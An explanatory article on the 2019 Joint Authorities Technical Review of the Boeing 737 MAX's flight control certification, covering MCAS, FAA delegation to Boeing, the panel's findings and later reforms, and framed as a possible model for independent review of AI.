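# The Joint Authorities Technical Review of the Boeing 737 MAX as a model for independent review of AI

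## What was the Joint Authorities Technical Review?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) was a panel of aviation specialists from the United States and nine foreign aviation authorities. In 2019 it examined how the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had certified the flight control system of the Boeing 737 MAX, after two of these airliners had crashed in less than five months. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. AI developers also do much of the safety testing of their own products, which makes the panel a possible model for independent review of AI.

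### The two crashes

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. On 29 October 2018 a MAX operating as Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 another, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 aboard. The numbers aboard, 346 in total, come from *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (Elwell, 2019), the acting FAA head's testimony to a House subcommittee.

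Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that Boeing had adapted from a military tanker. MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a pilot's command. It relies on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. On both flights, a wrong reading from that sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS. According to the preliminary evidence summarised in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Nine CAAs to Join FAA in 737 MAX Review* (2019), the pilots could not pull the nose back up.

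On 12 March 2019, the FAA said its review of the data still gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" (FAA, 2021). It grounded the MAX fleet the next day, after new evidence from the Ethiopian wreckage and refined satellite tracking pointed to similarities between the two flights.

### Certificates and delegation

A type certificate approves a design. Under federal law (OpenJurist, *49 U.S.C. § 44704*), the FAA issues one when it finds that an aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the agency's safety standards. An amended type certificate approves a changed version of a certified design. The first MAX model received one in March 2017, and the FAA (2026) issued another for the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026.

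The panel examined the approval of the 737 MAX's design, which is separate from the airworthiness certificate the FAA issues for each individual aircraft. To issue that certificate, the FAA must find that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation. An aircraft can therefore match its approved design in every detail and be in perfect repair while the design itself has a dangerous flaw.

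The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes the steps to a type certificate. The company briefs the agency on its aircraft and applies. The FAA then sets the certification basis, which is the set of rules the design must meet. The company drafts certification plans, which state the test, analysis or inspection it will use to show compliance with each rule. It does this work and submits the results, including its safety assessments. The FAA checks them and issues the certificate once it finds that the design complies with every rule. The company is therefore responsible for showing compliance, which Elwell thought the public did not understand well. For the MAX, the process took five years and included 297 certification flight tests.

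The FAA delegates some findings of compliance to people outside its own staff. The governing statute allows the head of the agency to delegate examination, testing and inspection to "a qualified private person", subject to supervision and review. Elwell traced the practice to the 1920s and noted that Congress had directed the agency in 2018 to delegate more. Most other aviation authorities also delegate.

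The FAA delegates certification work to experienced manufacturers mainly through the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a unit inside the company does the work on the agency's behalf. The FAA approves the unit's procedures manual and decides what to delegate on each project. In May 2019 there were 79 ODA holders. *Organization Designation Authorization*, by the law firm Adams and Reese, explains that the company pays the people in the unit, but they answer to the FAA when they do delegated work. The FAA itself issues the type certificate, so Elwell was correct about the final approval when he told the subcommittee that "This is not self-certification". However, Boeing employees made many of the judgements behind the approval of the MAX.

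At Boeing, engineering unit members make certification decisions on the FAA's behalf. The FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office (BASOO) made the findings that the agency kept for itself and supervised Boeing's ODA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's submission to the FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), reports that Boeing's ODA had about 1,500 people. The BASOO had 45, including 24 engineers, and covered five Boeing aircraft families.

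FAA rules required the ODA to work free of undue pressure from the rest of the company. However, engineering unit members had to try to resolve any difficulty inside the ODA first. Boeing's guidelines allowed them to contact the FAA directly only on technical questions about a documented method of compliance, and they then had to send the ODA a summary of the conversation. One of the panel's main subjects was how far these arrangements weakened the scrutiny of MCAS.

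### Who sat on the panel, and why

The FAA announced the panel on 2 April 2019, about three weeks after the grounding, to review the aircraft's original approval. Other reviews were already under way. The Secretary of Transportation had asked the department's Inspector General for a factual history of the certification and had set up a Special Committee on how the FAA certifies new aircraft. In May the FAA also convened a Technical Advisory Board, with experts from the Air Force, NASA, a federal transport research centre and the FAA, to examine Boeing's proposed fix to the MCAS software. The board's advice directly informed the decision to let the aircraft fly again.

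The review team first met on 29 April, but Ali Bahrami, the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety, did not issue its formal charter until 1 June. Besides the chair, it had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators: those of the European Union, Canada, Brazil, Australia, China, Japan, Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. The aircraft had crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, but the FAA's list of confirmed participants does not include Ethiopia. *International Panel To Convene on Max 8 Certification Probe* (Phelps, 2019), an early report, had listed it as a participant.

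The FAA excluded from its own contingent anyone who had taken part in certifying the MAX. It asked Christopher Hart, a former head of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigation agency, to chair the review. In *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, Hart (2019) said he had taken no pay from the FAA for the role so that the review would be fully objective. He also said he was not an expert in certification, and presented this as an advantage because he had no attachment to the way certification had always been done.

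These precautions dealt with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they did not make the panel independent of the FAA. Hart had worked at the agency for 14 years. The FAA also chartered the review, supplied some of its members and received the result.

Hart explained why the panel had so many foreign members by comparing the MAX with the two other airliners the FAA had grounded in the previous 40 years: the DC-10 in 1979, after an engine separated from a wing, and the Boeing 787 in 2013, after battery fires. In both cases a mechanical fault made the aircraft unfit to fly, regardless of who was flying it, so the country that built it took the lead in deciding when to ground it and when to release it. Hart said the MAX was different because its automation usually worked, and when it failed, some pilots coped and others did not. The crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it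 crashed had coped. Hart reasoned that if the fault lies in the interaction between aircraft and pilots, every country that licenses and trains pilots has to be involved in the decisions to ground an aircraft and to return it to service. All the authorities on the panel license pilots, and most of them also certify aviation products.

The argument explains who sat on the panel better than what the panel was asked to do. By this argument, other countries should share in decisions about grounding the plane and returning it to service, but the FAA had kept the panel out of those decisions.

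### How the panel worked

The FAA expected the work to take 90 days, but it took more than five months. The full panel met three times in Seattle, for a total of four weeks, and exchanged material electronically between meetings.

At the first meeting, in the spring, Boeing and the FAA gave briefings on the aircraft and its certification. The panel then split into seven subgroups, each with its own field:

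- the regulations and policy that the FAA had applied;
- compliance with the rules on flight characteristics and on operating limits and information;
- compliance with the rules on design, construction and equipment;
- Boeing's systems engineering practices;
- the ODA;
- operational suitability, maintenance and training;
- preliminary information from the accident investigations.

The second meeting, in midsummer, was the core of the review. Over two weeks the members went through compliance documents and related data that Boeing held. They also talked to Boeing engineers and FAA officials. At some point in the review they tried Boeing's engineering simulator and noticed that its manual trim wheel did not reproduce the forces a pilot would feel in the aircraft. Because they had the documents themselves, they could compare successive versions of Boeing's analyses with successive versions of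 the software, which they could hardly have done from briefings alone.

Drafting began after the second meeting, and at the third, later in the summer, the members considered the whole text. Before they finished, they let Boeing and the FAA check the factual material for accuracy. According to Hart, this check covered the objective information on which the members based their conclusions, and the text went through several rounds. Such a check guards against plain errors, but it also shows the organisations under review part of the material before it is final. The panel submitted its report on 11 October 2019.

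### Observations, findings and recommendations

The document is formally a "submittal" because the charter did not provide for a report. It has three kinds of entry. An observation is a noteworthy fact or issue from the review. A finding is a conclusion the panel drew from evidence such as design details and analyses. A recommendation is an action for the FAA to consider, and it states what the agency should do but not how to do it.

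The entries on the BASOO's staffing show how the observations, findings and recommendations are connected. The panel observed that Boeing's ODA had about 1,500 people and the BASOO had 45. It found that the BASOO's 24 engineers "may not be sufficient" for their workload, and it recommended that the FAA review the office's staffing. The review has 12 main recommendations, with 93 more detailed ones under them. Most of the detailed ones cite the observations and findings they rest on, so readers can trace a proposal back to its evidence and see where the evidence was thin. For example, the panel used "may" in its finding about the BASOO's engineers because it could not establish how experienced they were.

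The panel as a whole made the observations and findings, but the recommendations came from individual members. The charter encouraged members to make recommendations whether or not the others agreed, to bring out a diversity of views. Hart told the Senate that the panel therefore never checked or measured consensus. This spared the eleven organisations involved a negotiation that might have removed the sharpest proposals. It also means that outsiders cannot tell whether one member or all 28 supported a given recommendation.

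### Limits

The FAA asked the panel to review the certification of the flight control system and its interfaces, not the whole aircraft. The chair and co-chair could extend this scope, and the panel used that freedom to add recommendations on what should happen after a fatal accident. The review did not cover the MAX's return to service, the two accident investigations, or who was to blame.

Limited access to information was a second constraint. US export controls kept some material from the panel, as did Annex 13 of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency, which forbids participants in another country's accident investigation to disclose its progress or findings without that country's consent. The Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that such restrictions had reduced its capacity and efficiency. It had to rely on preliminary reports about the crashes,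 and Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air accident came out two weeks after the panel had finished. The members also did not see the contents of any MCAS briefings that Boeing may have given to FAA staff, which bear directly on how much the regulator knew.

The FAA had asked the panel to consider maintenance, including the training of mechanics and ground handlers, but no member had expertise in it. Although the panel consulted an FAA maintenance specialist, it reached no judgement and recommended that the agency conduct a study.

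The panel also could not compel the FAA to act. On the day the panel submitted its report, Steve Dickson, who by then headed the agency, promised to review every recommendation and "take appropriate action", which left the choice of action to the FAA.

Hart nevertheless called the panel unprecedented. He told the senators that no aviation safety regulator had before voluntarily asked for what amounted to an international peer review of its own certification process and then made the review public. Dickson used the same word in testimony on the Department of Transportation's website. Both men had a stake in the exercise, but Phelps, writing for the trade press before the panel had met, also thought the step unusual, since such inquiries had previously run under the FAA's primary authority. Foreign regulators had examined the MAX before, when the European and Canadian authorities each reviewed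 Boeing's development process for the aircraft's original approval. The 2019 review was new because the regulator invited its peers to examine its own work and the public could read their findings.

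## What did the panel find wrong with the certification of the 737 MAX?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had expanded the MCAS flight-control software during development without updating the software's safety assessment, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It also found weaknesses in the rules and guidance that Boeing and the FAA had followed. Each entry in the panel's report has a number and a letter: O for observation, F for finding or R for recommendation.

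### How MCAS outgrew its safety assessment

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation (NG). According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing discovered early on that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS to the existing speed trim system. MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold. It moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, then moved it back once the angle fell. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

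Boeing first wrote the software for tight turns at high speed, and Revision C of the software's requirements contained only high-speed values, as on the military tanker. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it added low-speed values in Revision D. Hart described the change as one from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but the panel saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C (Observation O6.9-F).

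Boeing had reasons for leaving the assessment alone. Its engineers considered high speed the critical case, so they concluded that adding low speeds required no revision. They also reasoned that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to a trimmed state after each. (An aircraft is in trim when it holds its attitude without the pilot pushing or pulling on the controls.)

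The NTSB reported that after the low-speed change in March 2016, Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazards in a motion simulator, and they left the severity ratings unchanged. The panel's observation therefore means that documented analysis was missing, not that nobody at Boeing reconsidered the risk. But the simulator tests had a serious gap because they left out most of what a crew would see and hear if a sensor failed.

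### Why the "worst case" hid the danger of one sensor

In its single and multiple failure analysis, Boeing examined how faults could spread through the aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered one scenario, in which one sensor stopped working while the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already rated this combination catastrophic, so it did not examine lesser sensor failures or update the analysis when it added MCAS.

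This shortcut is safe only if the precautions against the worst case also cover the milder ones. Two sensors failing together is much less likely than one failing alone, and a safety assessment can accept a very severe outcome if it is improbable enough. One false reading could cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while also setting off misleading warnings. This made the more likely failure dangerous, and the analysis did not cover it. The panel concluded in Finding F6.9-A that studying the worst case was not adequate to identify the hazardous effects of a single sensor failure.

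The design had little protection against such a failure. According to finding F6.1-A, MCAS did not compare sensors and lacked limits on its authority that matched the severity of the hazard. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* (2019), a republished Seattle Times article, adds that Boeing had reduced the trigger to a single sensor when it made MCAS more powerful. Boeing relied mainly on the pilots to correct a false activation. The panel found that this went against the company's own instructions, which called for engineers to consider removing a hazard, or adding design features and warnings, before relying on pilots.

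The panel also criticised how Boeing organised its safety assessments. The team that designed each system also assessed its safety, and the panel could not establish whether an independent safety group coordinated the assessments. Boeing kept the single and multiple failure analysis as an internal document, although the European regulator had already recommended that companies submit such studies for certification.

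### Why the unchanged sensor escaped review

A new design must meet the latest safety requirements, but the Changed Product Rule lets a modified design keep some older ones. The manufacturer must assess what it has changed and the "areas affected by the change". Under this test, the angle-of-attack sensors needed no new review, because Boeing had not changed them since the NG and none of its changes, including MCAS, affected how they worked.

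MCAS depended on the sensors, so a sensor that was as likely to fail as before could now cause the stabilizer to move. The panel therefore proposed in Recommendation R1.2 that the FAA require a review of "areas affecting a change" as well as the areas affected by it. It warned in Finding F1.7-A that seemingly small changes can affect the whole aircraft, including its crew.

According to the panel, the rule was supposed to assume that a change affects the whole aircraft unless the manufacturer shows otherwise, but Boeing's submissions worked upwards from individual changes and regulations. The FAA had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support newer safety requirements, even though parts of the 737's basic architecture dated from 1967. The agency's guidance on when a design needed a new type certificate focused on large structural changes and did not treat changes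 in software or in the crew's role as substantial.

Boeing also sought exceptions to newer requirements, including some on crew alerts, arguing that differences between the MAX and the NG might confuse pilots. Boeing was assuming that MAX pilots would already have flown the NG. Finding F6.12-A gives two counterexamples. Air Canada had not bought any 737 model before the MAX, and the first officer of the Ethiopian flight had gone directly to the MAX.

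FAA staff asked whether the many cockpit changes might together require more training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for such a review and that FAA guidance did not require one. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

### The four-second assumption

FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before correcting a fault during a flight test, often on the assumption that a pilot needs 1 second to recognise it and 3 seconds to react. The panel observed that manufacturers seemed to have turned this test procedure into a design assumption, namely that an airline pilot would respond correctly within 4 seconds. For MCAS, the calculation was:

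0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees of stabilizer movement

Boeing assumed that pilots could easily overcome a movement of this size, but the size depends on how quickly they respond. On the Ethiopian flight, the first automatic nose-down movement lasted 9 seconds, according to the NTSB. At the same rate, that would be about 2.4 degrees, and the captain's first correction reversed only part of it.

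The panel found no studies to support the timing in the guidance, but it did find research that suggested pilots need longer. In several FAA studies, general aviation pilots, who fly outside the airlines, took many seconds and sometimes many minutes to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study of working airline pilots also found times substantially longer than those in the guidance, even when the pilots expected the event. The research did not test MCAS failures, so it does not show how long pilots need to respond to them, but it does undermine the use of 4 seconds as a general allowance.

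The 3-second part of the assumed pilot response time goes back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and how to respond, while airline pilots on a routine flight don't expect one. Yet manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than 1 second.

To show that the aircraft remained controllable when out of trim, a related Boeing test used 3 seconds of stabilizer movement at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees. At the faster MCAS rate, the stabilizer would have moved 0.81 degrees in that time. Delay also makes recovery harder, because if the electric trim is unavailable, the crew must turn a wheel by hand, which takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further it is out of trim.

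The NTSB found a similar weakness in Boeing's simulator tests. The testers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The pilots therefore did not face the shaking control column or the alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings that accompanied the real failures. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, trim against it immediately and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. It therefore rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

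None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed the Lion Air aircraft safely the day before it crashed. That crew countered several activations before switching off the electric trim, and when the captain switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately.

The panel treated this as a failure of certification as well as design. According to Observation O2.1-A, nobody had singled out MCAS for extra scrutiny of human factors (how people interact with a system), so no test cases covered it. The FAA had very few human factors specialists in its certification service.

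### The one-in-ten-million target

The second calculation concerned how often MCAS could fail. For a failure rated "hazardous", the probability had to be no higher than 1 in 10 million. Boeing's assessment reached this target by including the chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly. It put that chance at 1 in 1,000. The calculation was then:

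1 in 1,000 × 1 in 10,000 = 1 in 10 million

The system itself therefore needed to achieve only about 1 in 10,000. Without the allowance for flight conditions, the requirement would have been a thousand times stricter.

In Observation O3.2-A, the panel objected that Boeing had taken the figure of 1 in 1,000 from guidance that used it to help select flight tests of how an aircraft handles. In the panel's view, using the figure to meet a numerical safety requirement was not standard industry practice.

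Another weakness, which the panel did not discuss, is that the multiplication treats the failure and the flight conditions as independent, even though software that wrongly pushes the nose down can itself take an aircraft into unusual conditions. The panel did not calculate how often MCAS would fail, so the example shows that Boeing relaxed the target for the system, but not that MCAS missed the stricter one.

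### Delegation and scattered information

The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the project's certification plans to Boeing's ODA, and delegated more later. The panel did not examine every other ODA, but the practice did not appear to be widespread at the FAA. The FAA at first retained responsibility for safety-critical areas, including system safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated those too (Finding F5.1-A). The panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. That is a judgement about what would have happened, but it is consistent with MCAS's lack of protection against a single faulty sensor.

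The BASOO had little capacity to do more of the certification work itself. Only 6 of its 24 engineers were senior. The panel found that it had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and that some of them were new engineers with limited airworthiness experience.

The panel found "signs of undue pressure" on the Boeing employees who did delegated work (Finding F5.3-A). The BASOO, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, had interviewed these employees and already required corrective action over such pressure. The panel suggested that conflicting priorities might be the cause, but it gave no individual cases and did not say how common the pressure was. AviationPros went further and attributed the pressure to managers who put cost and schedule first. The panel also found that the restrictions on contacting the FAA could prevent concerns from reaching the agency, and it recommended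 direct communication without fear of reprisal.

These problems mattered more because no single document gave the FAA a clear account of MCAS. Boeing had produced many of its submissions by revising documents for the NG, so the description of MCAS was spread across several of them. They did not clearly explain its design, inputs or the limits of its authority. Some, including the preliminary safety assessment, did not mention that MCAS had been extended to low speed. According to Finding F4.3-A, the hazard analysis also reached the FAA too late to influence the design, and only as a summary that left out important assumptions.

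The FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS" (Finding F2.7-A), but the information had gone to disconnected groups. For example, FAA flight-test staff knew about the changes to MCAS but the engineers responsible for certification did not, according to Courthouse News (2020), which was reporting on a review by the Transportation Department's Inspector General.

Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new or novel, partly because it already operated on the tanker. The panel disagreed because the MAX version differed in important ways. It believed a fully informed FAA would probably have required an issue paper, which formally records how the agency and a manufacturer resolve a certification question. It thought this would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

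The gaps extended to pilot training. Around the time of Revision D, Boeing removed information on MCAS from the draft crew manual, with no formal process to ensure that all the relevant specialists agreed. The FAA board that assessed training needs therefore lacked full information about the software. According to Finding F9.2-A, the board would not have known that anything was missing.

### Compliance and safety

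In Finding F1.4-A, the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding whether the MAX needed a new type certificate and which requirements applied to it. This conclusion does not fit the common account of a company that broke the rules and certified itself. But the panel had concerns about other parts of the certification. For example, it could not determine how the aircraft met one requirement for its autopilot, and it questioned the methods behind the stall tests.

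The panel wrote that extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" as long as the FAA is sufficiently involved and supervises the work properly, but it found that these conditions were missing for MCAS. Hart told the Senate that some form of delegation would probably become more necessary, because regulators find it increasingly hard to recruit and keep leading specialists in fast-moving technologies.

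Hart's letter to the FAA distinguished more broadly between compliance and safety. A design complies if it meets every requirement that applies to it, but it can still be dangerous if the requirements don't cover some hazard. Such gaps become more likely as systems grow more complex and interact in unforeseen ways. Some Boeing engineers described their work to the panel as meeting individual requirements, and did not necessarily understand the safety reasons behind them.

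Later inquiries agreed that the process had weaknesses, but some judged them more harshly. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But it concluded that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its staff were independent enough.

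Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee reached a more severe verdict in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They blamed "regulatory capture", meaning the FAA had come to serve the company it regulated. They also argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months proved that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The crashes show that compliance failed to ensure safety in this case, but not how much of the failure came from the rules and how much from the way Boeing and the FAA applied them. The panel found problems with both.

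### What the panel recommended

In many of its 12 main recommendations, the panel called for manufacturers and the FAA to assess the aircraft as a whole, including the people who fly and maintain it. It wanted the FAA to revise the Changed Product Rule with other regulators and to set criteria for when an old design needs substantial change or a new type certificate. It also wanted the FAA to reject analyses that rely on a single worst case, and manufacturers to track their assumptions so that they reassess the hazards when a design changes. The panel said companies should have a safety function that is independent of their design teams, with the authority to influence the design.

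The panel also recommended that the FAA become involved in certification earlier, learn of every design change and question the manufacturer's assumptions. It said the agency should review its staffing, update outdated guidance and apply its rules consistently.

The members asked for better evidence where a design depends on human behaviour. They recommended basing assumptions about pilot response times on scientific studies, employing more human factors specialists and including ordinary airline crews in some training evaluations. They also wanted a documented process for deciding what goes into pilots' manuals, and training in recovering an aircraft that is badly out of trim.

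The FAA uses numerical risk limits to judge how quickly an airline fleet needs a correction. In the last recommendation, members suggested that the FAA could cut the limit for a fleet to between 10% and 25% of its normal value after a fatal crash. They argued that a second fatal crash with the same cause does far more harm than the first, so the FAA should tolerate less risk of one.

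## What changed after the panel reported?

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, 13 months after the panel submitted its report. By then Boeing had redesigned MCAS, but the FAA had put off most of the panel's recommendations. Congress ordered wider reforms in December 2020. Since 2025 the FAA has given back to Boeing a power it took away after the crashes.

### The FAA's reply to the panel

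On 18 November 2020, the day it lifted the grounding, the FAA (2020) published a summary of its review of the aircraft, with a reply to each of the panel's 12 main recommendations. It classed ten of the recommendations as matters for future policy, usually adding that the change would need research and coordination with other authorities, and gave no dates.

In these replies, the FAA was explaining how each recommendation affected the MAX's return to service, not refusing the recommendations. The panel itself had asked the agency to revise the Changed Product Rule together with other regulators. But the replies gave no dates, so outsiders had little basis for holding the agency accountable.

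The other two replies mostly described work the FAA had already done. The panel had asked it to check the MAX's compliance with three rules, on flight guidance, the flight manual and stalls, and the FAA answered that its evaluation of the redesign had covered all three. The panel had also asked for better development assurance, the practice of tracking requirements and assumptions to find design errors. In reply, the FAA cited an audit of Boeing's software development it had done with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

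The FAA changed how it worked on this one project. It delegated none of the compliance findings on the redesign to Boeing's ODA, and it brought in staff from other offices to help the BASOO. In its reply on safety culture, the FAA presented this closer involvement as a response to the panel's findings. Its review of the redesign occupied more than 40 people full-time and took over 60,000 hours.

### The redesign of MCAS

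MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack sensors, so a single false reading should no longer activate it. It acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and it stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the nose.

The FAA also dropped the reasoning behind the four-second assumption. It required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. While reviewing the whole system, Boeing and the FAA found another failure that violated this requirement, an extremely unlikely one in the flight control computers. Boeing added a monitor that detects and shuts down wrong stabilizer commands from the computers. It also wrote or revised eight crew procedures, and pilots had to train in a full flight simulator.

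The panel deserves little credit for the redesign. The FAA had told Boeing to address the software after the Lion Air crash, months before the panel existed, and had given the panel no role in the return to service. The Technical Advisory Board, which did review the redesign, set 11 action items that Boeing and the FAA had to complete. One required proof that Boeing's failure analysis covered combinations of failures in different systems, which is similar to the panel's criticism of that analysis. But the board discussed this item with Boeing on 23 September 2019, more than two weeks before the panel reported. The joint software audit also followed a recommendation from the board.

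Credit for changes concerning pilot response times cannot be divided between the panel and the NTSB. The NTSB issued its own recommendations on the subject two weeks before the panel did, and the FAA said it would consider all similar recommendations in a single plan.

Some critics doubted that the tests of the redesign were independent. In December 2020 a Senate committee reported that Boeing officials had "inappropriately coached" FAA test pilots during the recertification. Families of victims of the Ethiopian Airlines crash then asked the FAA to rescind its approval, according to Claims Journal (2020), but the agency let it stand.

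### EASA's separate review

The European Union's regulator, EASA, had a place on the panel and also reviewed the design itself. The FAA's decision to return the MAX to service applied only to US airlines and US-registered aircraft, and other authorities had to decide for themselves. EASA could therefore keep the MAX out of European service until Boeing met its conditions, a power the panel lacked. EASA looked beyond MCAS to other parts of the flight controls and approved the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

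EASA also had better access to evidence than the panel had. Export controls had kept some material from the panel, but the FAA reported that all the foreign authorities reviewing the redesign saw the same data from Boeing.

One of EASA's conditions was a mandatory training programme with simulator sessions. *Ungrounding of Boeing MAX Aircraft*, by Clifford Law Offices, a firm representing victims' families, quotes EASA's proposed directive. The FAA also required simulator training, so EASA's leverage is clearer from Boeing's commitment to go beyond the redesign in making the aircraft resistant to sensor failures.

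### The 2020 Act

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. In a Congressional Research Service report, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, Elias (2021) traces the Act to the two crashes and describes several inquiries that preceded it. The Act repealed two provisions from 2018 that had directed the FAA to streamline certification, partly by making full use of its power to delegate.

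The table lists the panel's main recommendations alongside the FAA's replies and the parts of the Act on the same subjects. A matching provision does not prove that the panel inspired it or that the FAA has carried it out.

| Panel's recommendation | FAA's reply, November 2020 | Related part of the 2020 Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge changed designs as whole aircraft | Future policy | Changed products and amended type certificates |
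| 2. Update old rules and guidance | Future policy | Review of human factors requirements |
| 3. Check compliance with three rules | Evaluated for the redesign | None specific to these rules |
| 4. Involve the FAA earlier | Future policy; involved from the start of the redesign | Disclosure of safety-critical information; joint project teams |
| 5. Review BASOO staffing and pressure on ODA staff | Future policy; extra staff for the redesign | FAA approval of ODA staff; ban on interference |
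| 6. Promote safety culture and independent safety functions | Future policy; closer FAA involvement in the redesign | Safety management systems; expert review |
| 7. Give human factors more weight | Future policy; outside specialists on the advisory board | Human factors education and research |
| 8. Improve development assurance | Joint audit with EASA | System safety assessments |
| 9. Connect certification with airline operations | Future policy | Pilot operational evaluations |
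| 10. Document the choice of manual contents; review trim training | Future policy; manuals checked for the redesign | Pilot training standards |
| 11. Study maintenance and ground handling training | Future policy | Support for maintenance schools, but not the study |
| 12. Review risk policy after fatal crashes | Future policy | Review of the FAA's risk assessment method |

The Act's main limit on delegation covers features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour for such a feature before delegating a finding of compliance or the review of its safety assessment. Routine tasks are exempt. Under this rule, FAA staff would have had to examine the four-second assumption before handing the MCAS safety documents to Boeing's ODA. But the protection still depends on someone recognising the danger, and Boeing had rated an unwanted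 MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous".

Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including the purpose, design and failure modes of any system that acts on the flight controls without a command from the crew, such as MCAS. The duty applies whether or not the manufacturer considers the system novel, so Boeing could no longer play down such a system on the grounds that it had flown on a tanker.

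Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each person a manufacturer newly selects for its ODA unit. This requirement goes further than the panel's main recommendation, which was only to review staffing and working conditions. The Act also makes it unlawful to interfere with these employees' certification duties, and Elias notes that interference includes undue pressure and assigning them conflicting work. Companies may not forbid them to contact the FAA, which is close to what the panel recommended.

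Congress directed the FAA to write rules on system safety assessments. These must require manufacturers to assess each significant design change, update the assessment after later changes, assume realistic pilot response times, and give the FAA their data and assumptions. Boeing had done little of this when it extended MCAS to low speed. Both the panel and the NTSB had criticised the assumptions about pilots, so the panel deserves only some of the credit for this part.

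The panel probably had more influence on the provision on changed products, which resembles its first recommendation. Congress told the FAA to lead international work on amended type certificates and to start a rulemaking within two years to revise its process for issuing them. It left the FAA to decide in the new rules how far certain design characteristics should rule out an amended certificate.

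The Act barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 without a modern crew-alerting system, which the unfinished MAX 7 and MAX 10 lacked. Congress exempted both that month and, in exchange, required improvements across the MAX fleet, with deadlines that would start once the FAA approved the MAX 10.

### The expert panel of 2024

The Act also ordered an expert review of safety culture at Boeing and other companies with ODAs. The FAA named 24 experts in January 2023, two years after Congress called for the review. They came from NASA, the FAA, airlines, engine makers and labour unions, among others. One was Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer whose sister died in the Ethiopian crash. The 2019 panel had consisted almost entirely of regulators, with no representatives of airlines or unions and no relatives of victims.

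The experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews. Their report, published in February 2024, made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. They found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Many employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised its ODA to reduce interference, but managers could still retaliate against ODA staff through decisions on pay and furlough order. The experts also found that Boeing gave too little weight to human factors and pilots' views in design.

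Managers still had some ways to punish people who made unwelcome decisions, even though a ban on interference was in force. This finding is the most direct test of whether the reforms had fixed the problem of undue pressure, but the review did not establish how often managers used those ways.

### The door plug failure and the audits

On 5 January 2024, while the experts were finishing their work, a door plug (a panel covering an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. Nobody was seriously injured. FLYING's *DOT Audit* attributes the failure to improper installation of the plug. The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month.

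This was a fault in building an aircraft, not in approving its design, so it lay outside what the 2019 panel had examined. But since the grounding, the FAA had reviewed each new MAX in person and issued the airworthiness certificates itself. Its final check had not caught the fault on this aircraft, which Boeing had delivered about two months earlier.

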